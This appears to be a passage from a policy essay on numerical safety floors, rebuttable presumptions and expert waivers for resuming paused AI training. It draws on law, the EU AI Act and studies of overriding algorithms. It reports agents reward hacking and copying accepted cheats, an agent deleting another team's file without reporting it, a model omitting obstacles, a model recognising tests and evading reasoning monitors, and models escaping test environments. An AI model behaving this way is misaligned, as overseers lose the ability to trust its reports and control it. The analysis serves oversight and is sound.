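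| Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Daily failures at that rate, with ten million actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

A model could therefore pass 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail about 1,000 times a day in heavy use. Smaller tests prove much less. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after off-limits targets in a test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. If the company ran 100 trials, that result would rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

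Requiring a perfect record also delays good systems. If the floor is one failure in 10,000 trials, a model ten times better would still have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A longer test can allow a few failures. With 100,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, a model exactly at the floor would pass about 3 percent of the time, while the better model would pass more than 99 percent of the time. The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of allowed failures in advance. Otherwise, a developer could stop when the record looked good, or patch the model after each failure and rerun the same tests until it passed.

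Testing of this kind is impractical for showing that catastrophes are rare enough. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts they understand and can test separately. AI developers do not yet understand the parts of a large neural network well enough to do the same.

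### When a clean record misleads

Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent trials. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 30,000 runs spread over 25 scenarios provide no more information than 25 trials. Zero failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent across scenarios of that kind.

Agents that work together can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer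 had rejected the cheat. Testing whole networks would catch this cheating, most of which would be missed by testing agents one at a time, but 256 agents that can copy each other provide much less evidence than 256 separate trials.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose they cover 99 percent of the situations that arise in use, and the model fails 1 time in 100 in the rest. Those failures alone would bring the overall failure rate to 1 in 10,000, the most that a 1 in 10,000 floor allows, and none of them would appear in the tests. A monitor that misses violations also weakens the result. If it catches only 60 percent of them, 30,000 trials without an alarm support a bound of 1 in 6,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

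### What current tests measure

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

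The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but a floor would often apply to closer cases. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. With a floor of 5 percent, the model would pass if the rule used its measured rate of 4.1 percent, but fail if the rule required the whole interval to be below 5 percent. Whoever writes a resumption test has to specify which rule applies. Gray Swan also designed the scenarios to expose cheating, so the rates do not predict how often the same agents would cheat in everyday work.

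A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other dangers. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a separate test of whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. OpenAI found in two tests that GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, was more likely than its predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

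Averages over single tries can also hide unreliability. If each answer were independent, a model that refuses a dangerous request 97 percent of the time would refuse it five times in a row only 86 percent of the time, and an attacker can ask repeatedly. A stricter floor would count a request as refused only if the model refused all of several repeats and rewordings.

### Models that recognize tests

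GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate may mean that the model cheats less, or that it has become better at detecting when it is being checked. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model behaved well on Gray Swan's test because it recognized the test, but the cheating rate alone cannot rule that out.

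Clean trials would provide much less evidence of safety if the model could recognize tests. If a model recognized 99 percent of tests and never misbehaved in those, only about 300 of 30,000 clean trials would be informative. Those 300 would show that it misbehaves less than 1 percent of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. At ten million actions a day, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 failures daily.

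Training may push models to please their graders, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly, even where that differs from what users or developers want. A model could therefore score well because it had learned what graders reward, and behave differently where it expected no grading. A model that meets the floor during a pause may also become more inclined to please its grader once reinforcement learning resumes, so testers would have to retest it during the training run.

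### Secret, outside and refreshed tests

One reply is to keep the tests secret, as Gray Swan does with its benchmark items so that they stay out of training data. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, found agents solving tasks in a public cybersecurity benchmark by looking up answers or walkthroughs online, three times for GPT-5 and once for o3. Secrecy prevents this, but it does not stop a model from noticing that a situation looks artificial. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the test is any good.

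Outside testers help limit a developer's control over which tests are run and which results are published, but they still need money and access. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal. This is better than self-testing, though a regulator might want testers who don't sell to developers.

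Testers can also write new items for every round, so a developer gains nothing by training on the old ones. But this makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. If a model fails in March and passes in June, the model may have improved or the June items may have been easier. Running an unchanged older model on both sets would help testers distinguish these explanations.

None of these replies solves the problem of models recognizing tests. Testers would need to make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, which often means giving the model real access, and that is dangerous in itself. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online, only weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Records of real use would be more natural evidence,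 but a paused model produces few.

Adversarial resistance and planted faults are the most reliable measures when a developer is trying to reach the floor, provided that outsiders choose the attackers and plant the faults. The developer's easiest way to improve either number is then to build stronger safeguards or better audits. A model can't raise its security level by behaving well, but a developer can satisfy a checklist on paper, so a serious attempt to break in is better evidence than the level itself. A developer can lower the measured rate of harmful actions by training on similar tests, and a model can lower it by recognizing the tests. An estimated probability of catastrophe is the weakest floor because the developer can lower it by changing an assumption without changing the system.

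### Anthropic gives up its fixed tests

Anthropic once wrote more of its testing rules as numbers. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. With a sixfold buffer, these evaluations had to give warning at about a sixth of the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at which Anthropic expected a model to become dangerous. The policy also set a minimum budget of 1 percent of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A minimum budget makes testers less likely to underestimate a model because they put too little effort into testing it.

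Anthropic dropped these rules in October 2024, when it switched to an affirmative case for each model. It was worried about missed dangers and false alarms. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve in advance, and new research made prescribed methods obsolete. The company concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from real adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

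A budget of 1 percent might be generous for one model and inadequate for another, and nobody had shown that the right buffer was six rather than three or ten. But an auditor could check the company's records to see whether the company had spent 1 percent. To check whether the company has matched the effort of likely adversaries, the auditor must first decide who they are and what they would try.

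Anthropic, which takes the flexible approach, has also had to rewrite its rules. It changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The case for common thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a return to fixed numerical thresholds, set as minimum standards for every company and measured by a shared method. Companies could adopt stricter ones. When each developer writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests, outsiders cannot compare the results, and a company can set weak thresholds while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. Crossing a common threshold would trigger extra safeguards rather than allow training to resume, but measuring it raises the same problems.

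Anterola and colleagues first estimate the expected harm from hacking by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. They do this for several types of attack, with and without AI, and then adjust for how widely the model is available. They estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to a baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Keeping the addition below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under unrestricted access. They present these figures as illustrations because many of the inputs are their own estimates.

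A model crosses their lowest threshold for hacking by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a fixed software setup. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both models appeared in April 2026. OpenAI added safeguards because of its own framework, but Anthropic's framework had no hacking threshold. A common threshold would have required both companies to act.

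Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, however. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, as Anterola and colleagues point out. They require the lower end of this range to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. But with their method, the lower end rises above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so one attempt can still decide it. They also list success rates below 5 percent for models that failed all ten attempts, but ten failures rule out only rates above about 26 percent. A resumption test that required a rate below 5 percent would need about 60 failed attacks in a row.

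For automated AI research, the proposed threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. This roughly matches Anthropic's standard of double speed for a year, because each produces a year's worth of extra progress. Anterola and colleagues apply the threshold to an index that combines many benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores rose by 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 and well below the fivefold threshold. The calculation uses release dates, and the paper notes that a company could delay a release to avoid crossing the threshold.

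The method yields no usable threshold for biological weapons because no available test covers the whole path to an attack, has outside validation and is still hard enough for current models. Anthropic, for example, measured how much its AI models improved people's work on weapons-related protocols, with a twofold improvement as the warning level. The figure was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was below 2. The later dip could be noise, or the model may have underperformed because it recognized the trial.

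Anthropic's objection to fixed tests applies to part of this proposal. Success in the simulated attack keeps rising with the number of tokens, so a model that fails with 100 million may succeed with more. A fixed token budget makes companies' results comparable but will understate what a determined attacker could do. The lowest hacking threshold was also too late to serve as a warning when the paper appeared in July, because two models had crossed it three months earlier. The paper proposes higher thresholds, but these will also need replacing. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview still provide a strong argument for some common number. The two models were similarly dangerous, and the companies that made them had different obligations only because they had written different rules.

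### Ruling out without certifying

One serious violation in a fair test proves that a system can fail in that way, however many other trials went well. A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for situations like those tested, and only if the model did not behave differently because it recognized the test. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe their hacking threshold as a minimum tripwire and "not a standalone release rule".

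In a resumption test, missing the floor is therefore a good reason to continue the pause, while reaching it only allows the experts to begin their assessment. Gray Swan's results are already precise enough to reject a model that cheats in half of its runs, but a rate of 0.8 percent on 25 scenarios can't establish that a model is safe to train further.

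## Presumptions that experts can set aside only with stated reasons

In a resumption test, a missed floor can create a rebuttable presumption against resuming training, which holds unless someone gives sufficient reasons against it. Courts use presumptions for facts that are usually true but hard to prove. If a sender shows that she mailed a stamped and correctly addressed letter, American courts generally presume that it arrived, but the addressee can try to show that it didn't.

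How much the addressee has to show depends on which burden the presumption shifts. The burden of production requires a party to offer evidence that a reasonable person could believe, while a party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court is still unconvinced at the end. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. Once the addressee credibly testifies that no letter came, the presumption no longer applies, and the sender has to persuade the court from the evidence as a whole that the letter arrived. If the presumption also shifted the burden of persuasion, the addressee would have to show that the letter probably never arrived.

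A developer that had missed a safety floor could easily meet a burden of production by hiring someone to argue in a report that the tests were flawed. That would end the presumption against it. To have much effect in a resumption test, the presumption therefore has to shift the burden of persuasion. The rule also has to set a standard of proof, because "more likely than not" is much easier to satisfy than "clear and convincing", the stricter standard that American courts use for some civil claims.

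### Refusals and waivers

An override is an expert decision that goes against the numerical result. It can be a refusal, which keeps the pause in place even though the developer has met the floor, or a waiver, which lets training resume even though the developer has missed it. The combined test allows only refusals, because meeting its floor is a necessary condition for resuming training. If experts can waive the floor, the numerical result instead counts as strong evidence, which they may decide other considerations outweigh.

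Meeting the floor could also create a presumption in favor of resuming, so that training restarts unless the experts find sufficient reasons to refuse. In the earlier example with undecided experts, shifting the burden this way raised the rate of false resumption from 2 to 5 percent. A legislature might accept that increase if it feared a panel would stall indefinitely.

Waivers are riskier than they look, because most of the systems that miss a good floor are unsafe. In the same example, the floor stops 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If 50 of 100 paused systems are unsafe, 45 unsafe systems and 5 safe ones miss the floor. Suppose the experts waive it for one in five of these safe systems and one in fifty of the unsafe ones. Even discriminating this well, they would release an average of 0.9 unsafe systems for every safe one. Adding these waivers to the combined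 test would raise false resumption from 2 to 3.8 percent and lower needless delay only from 28 to 26 percent.

The experts' usual standard for approval would be a poor basis for waiving the floor. At the example's approval rates, they would approve 4 safe systems and 9 unsafe ones out of the 50 that missed the floor. They therefore need much stronger evidence to waive the floor than to approve a system that met it.

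The case for allowing waivers anyway is that the floor may be faulty. A test might count harmless actions as violations, or a change in the software around a model might make an old measurement meaningless. If the experts can't waive a faulty floor, somebody will come under pressure to rewrite it, as the Federal Reserve's committee rewrote its unemployment threshold. A waiver at least keeps the number in place and records the exception.

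Some legal philosophers doubt that a presumption is a stable compromise. They argue that an expert has to consider all the reasons to judge whether those against following a number are strong enough. She may as well then do whatever seems best overall, counting the value of following the rule as one more consideration. The presumption still matters in close cases, where someone who respects it follows the number even if she thinks an exception would be slightly better. But an outsider can't see how much weight she gave the presumption unless she has to explain her decision.

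### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption, which experts and officials can set aside in both directions, about which general-purpose models the law treats as posing "systemic risk". The provider of a designated model must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. Designation does not determine whether a training run must stop or may restart.

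Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold was still in force in late July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them.

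The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules put the burden of producing evidence on the provider. The provider also bears the burden of persuasion, since Article 52 requires it to demonstrate its case. A provider that denies that its model has high-impact capabilities must offer arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, which suggests that close cases go against the provider. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

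Providers are supposed to estimate their computing use before a large run begins, so a rebuttal may concern a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission will therefore consider forecasts of benchmark scores as well as actual results. It will not accept safeguards as a ground for rebuttal, because it regards them as a way of managing a risk that is still present. A resumption test would have to take safeguards into account, because much of its purpose is to determine whether they work.

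Other parts of the procedure would also suit a waiver. A provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers its arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, gives it access to the file and hears its response. The final decision gives reasons whether the Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If the facts later change substantially, or the provider's information proves seriously incomplete or misleading, the provider has to notify the Commission again and may lose its exemption. Under a similar rule for waivers, training would stay paused while the experts considered a request, and they could withdraw a waiver if its factual basis no longer held.

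The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. A successful rebuttal resembles a waiver in a resumption test, because it lifts the stricter treatment that applies above the threshold. Designating a model below the threshold resembles a refusal to end the pause, because officials impose stricter treatment even though the threshold does not require it.

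A panel of scientists can prompt such a designation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, and a simple majority of them can issue an alert about a model. Article 90 requires the alert to describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to, so the panel has less power than the experts in a combined test. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, reports that the panel had contributed questions to inquiries about models breaching containment at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it mentions no alert.

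A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment after six months, and again six months after each unsuccessful reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. These rules are a sensible way to limit repeated applications, because ten attempts would take about five years and the provider would need new reasons each time.

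The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision on any rebuttal of the computing threshold. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because enforcement is recent. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Article 52 also requires a public list of models with systemic risk but does not require the Commission to publish its reasons, so outsiders might learn of a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a model is missing from the list.

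The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large online platforms, has a nearly identical rebuttal clause and a fuller record of its use. The law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if its size and number of users exceed set figures. In September 2023, the Commission accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should not count, although all three exceeded the thresholds. It rejected arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, including that its market value came mainly from its business in China. ByteDance sued, and in July 2024 the EU's General Court found some errors in the Commission's analysis but upheld the result. The presumption was strong, but companies could overcome it, and those that failed could have a court review the Commission's reasoning.

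The AI Act's threshold may become less useful as evidence of high-impact capabilities. The law defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve while the threshold stays the same. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As more ordinary models cross 10²⁵, more providers will have a good argument for an exception. The Commission can amend the threshold, which would make more sense than granting many providers the same exception.

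*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. That fairly describes the power to designate models below the threshold, but the threshold itself lets providers know in advance when they must notify the Commission. A more practical weakness is that providers calculate their own computing use. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. A developer trying to end a pause would have even more reason to distort its figures.

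### What makes a stated reason bind

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains that a duty to give reasons can constrain someone who is otherwise free to decide, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a panel waives the floor for one developer because all of its model's violations were deletions of temporary files. The panel has then implied that deleting temporary files doesn't matter much, and the next developer with a similar record can demand the same treatment. Schauer doesn't think the commitment is absolute. The panel may find a relevant difference or admit that its reason was wrong, but it can't ignore what it wrote. He also recognizes the drawback that anyone who gives a reason commits herself about cases she hasn't seen.

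A vague reason for a waiver constrains nobody. If a panel writes that resuming is safe "in all the circumstances", it hasn't committed itself to anything when the next applicant comes. A useful reason explains why the number doesn't mean what it usually would. For example, the panel might find that 12 of 15 violations came from one faulty tool, and then report the rate without them. Confidence in the developer's staff would not be a useful reason, because it wouldn't justify discounting any of the 15.

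Experts should write their reasons before a company announces a restart, while they can still discover that the argument doesn't work. If they write afterward, they are likely to defend the restart. They should also state what would change their finding, such as a single attempt to disable a monitor in the next 10,000 trials. Anyone could then check later results against the waiver without guessing what the panel would have considered alarming.

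Published dissents help a reviewer find the weakest part of the majority's argument. They also show the public when a decision was close. The panel can't always publish its full reasons, because some would reveal how to defeat a safeguard or speed up a competitor's research. In those cases it could publish the vote and the main grounds, and give the full reasons to a reviewer with access to the evidence.

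The US Clean Air Act shows how court review can enforce a duty to give reasons. The Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits on common air pollutants, with advice from an independent scientific committee. If a proposed limit differs significantly from the committee's recommendations, the agency must explain why. In 2006, the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that the agency had not adequately explained how 15 would protect public health, and sent the decision back. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

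The agency can still overrule the scientists if it explains why. In 2008, it set the limit for ozone at 0.075 parts per million, above the committee's unanimous recommendation of 0.060 to 0.070. In 2013, the same court upheld the part of that decision meant to protect health. The committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation rested on science and how much on its view of the right degree of protection, which was for the agency to decide. Experts who refuse to end a pause could have the same problem. Their refusal will be harder to overturn if they state their findings about the system separately from their view of how much risk society should accept.

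Writing reasons takes work, so a duty to give them discourages whichever decision it applies to. If experts must justify a refusal at length but can approve with a signature, a divided panel that is short of time will tend to approve. A resumption test meant mainly to prevent false resumption should therefore require reasons for approvals and waivers too.

### Federal sentencing before and after *Booker*

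Since 1987, US federal judges have had to give reasons for imposing a sentence outside a numerical range. Sentencing guidelines set this range, in months, based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. A judge who goes outside it must state specific reasons in court and, since 2003, in writing. The range was originally binding unless a case had some feature that the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, had not adequately considered. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory but kept the duty to give reasons.

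The Sentencing Commission's figures show how often judges stayed within the range:

| Period | Sentences within the range | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | About 80% | Range binding |
| 2001 | 64% | Range binding |
| Early 2004 | About 72% | Range binding, with stricter appellate review since 2003 |
| 2006 | 62% | Range advisory |
| 2010 | 55% | Range advisory, with deferential review since late 2007 |
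| 2014 | 46% | Same |
| 2019 | 51% | Same |
| Early 2020s | Low to mid 40s | Same |

The totals overstate how often judges rejected the guidelines on their own initiative. Prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, often because the defendant had helped with an investigation. Such requests also explain much of the decline during the 1990s. Judges went below the range without the government's backing in about 12 percent of cases in 2006 and about 20 percent by the mid-2010s.

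One reading is that the rule eroded even though judges kept giving reasons. Compliance changed with the strictness of review. It rose after Congress told appeals courts in 2003 to examine departures afresh, and fell after *Booker*. It fell further after *Gall v. United States* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that appeals courts must defer to trial judges' decisions and may not demand extraordinary circumstances. The reasons were often too general to constrain anyone. Judges record them by checking boxes on a form, and the ones they check most include the nature of the offense and the defendant's history, which exist in every case. Courts keep the form confidential, although judges must also explain their reasons in open court.

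Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist, found in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) that the effect of being assigned a harsher judge on a defendant's sentence roughly doubled after *Booker*. Reducing such disparities had been a main purpose of the guidelines.

The other reading is that judges left the range because parts of it were wrong. For years, the guidelines treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine. The Sentencing Commission itself repeatedly told Congress that this ratio was unjustified. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the ratio, and in 2010 Congress cut it to 18 to 1. Judges have also rejected much of the guideline for possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images. Only about 30 percent of those sentences were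 within the range in 2019. The guideline increases the penalty for using a computer, which nearly every offender now does, so the increase no longer separates worse offenders from others.

If the guidelines are bad, judges should depart from them in the same direction for the same crimes, and the crack and image cases fit this pattern well. Bad guidelines don't easily explain why compliance across federal crime as a whole followed the strictness of review. Yang's result fits either reading, since judges who correct a bad guideline will give different sentences from judges who follow it. The figures are good evidence that a duty to give reasons won't by itself preserve a rule, but much weaker evidence that the judges who departed were mistaken, because a falling compliance rate doesn't show which sentences were better.

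*Booker* also left the sentencing range with less force than a presumption would give a numerical floor in a resumption test. The Supreme Court later held that trial judges may not presume a sentence within the range to be reasonable, though appeals courts may. The years since 2005 therefore show what happens when judges must explain their departures but need not overcome a presumption. The years when the range was binding with exceptions are a closer comparison for such a test, and compliance then was higher, though far from complete.

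Federal courts sentence more than 60,000 people a year, so the Sentencing Commission can see where judges keep departing from a guideline and revise it. In November 2025, it removed most of its listed grounds for departure, which judges had come to use less than their wider discretion under *Booker*. A panel overseeing a pause, by contrast, might decide only a few cases in several years. That would be too few to wait for a pattern, so even a second waiver on the same ground would be reason enough to reconsider the floor.

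## Evidence on what happens when people overrule a number or a checklist

The best argument for letting people overrule a number comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person sticks with the formula. Broken legs are so rare that the researchers who built the formula saw none in several hundred cases.

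A resumption test could also produce a broken-leg case. For example, a model might meet the floor, and an engineer might then discover that the monitor was off during half of the trials. Anyone can check that fact, and it takes no elaborate theory to see that it undermines the result. An expert's impression that a model's answers are evasive is much harder to check, though it may still be right.

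Meehl nevertheless thought that people should overrule formulas very rarely. Suppose a formula gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Someone who reverses it 20 times has to find all ten of its errors to match the formula's accuracy, because the other ten reversals turn right answers into wrong ones. In a 1989 review, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

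This arithmetic treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If wrongly resuming training does nine times as much harm as needlessly delaying it, experts should refuse to resume whenever they think there is more than a 10 percent chance that a system is unsafe. They can then reasonably refuse even when the system is probably safe, and they should waive a numerical floor only if they are at least 90 percent sure that the system is safe.

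In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in which people and a mechanical rule predicted the same outcomes in health or human behavior. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the remaining half or so, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the rules. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, although one might expect interviews to reveal exceptions such as a broken leg. Grove and Meehl had earlier attributed the few results favoring clinicians to chance and to the clinicians having more data than the formula.

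These comparisons mostly test a person's judgment alone against a rule alone. They don't show what happens when a person sees the rule's answer and overrules it only sometimes, as experts in a resumption test would. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect different priorities. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) finds that doctors and diagnostic rules probably differ because they use different thresholds of evidence for diagnosing a disease. Which is better then depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

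### Managers who hired against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides directly, using data from 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-center jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of some 400,000 applicants.

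The main outcome was how long workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent several weeks in paid training. The firms introduced the test in different places at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25 percent longer, even though managers could ignore the test.

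A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions that their applicant pools allowed. Among managers at the same location who were choosing from similar pools, Hoffman and colleagues found that a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had relevant information that the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

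Data on output per hour, available for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, showed no sign that the managers were looking for productive workers who happened to leave sooner. The data did not record whether green applicants had turned down offers, which might explain the result. But the result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where a manager was less likely to run out of them.

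They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer, and yellow applicants about 12 percent longer, than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Nobody assigned discretion to managers at random, so those who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. The study also can't show that a ban on exceptions would have worked best, since a manager's few clearest exceptions may have been good ones. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that private judgment may be more useful in skilled work, and cite evidence that expert reviewers of scientific proposals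 notice things that CVs and other quantitative measures don't capture.

### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed the judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or get arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm estimated these risks from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

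A judge who overrides an algorithm may agree with its ranking of who is most dangerous but want to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they compared her choices with the 80 percent the algorithm rated safest.

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated it by comparing judges. The court's shift rotation gave judges similar mixes of defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The behavior of those defendants shows roughly what would happen if every defendant below that score went free. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent, and repeated this for a range of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at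 each judge's release rate.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overall, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, but the overall misconduct rates also suggest that the judges did worse than random release. The rate was 15.9 percent among the people they released, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if they had released everyone.

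The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the differences between them well. To study what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues had to widen the group to include any judge with more than a 10 percent chance of matching or beating the algorithm. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts it used. Neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted who was in this group, but former police officers were less likely to be in it.

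The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also harsher toward defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicted misconduct well. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

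An expert panel might react the same way to a frightening incident at another company. But an AI incident can be evidence about other developers' models if they share a training method or safeguard, so the panel would have to ask whether the same cause is present.

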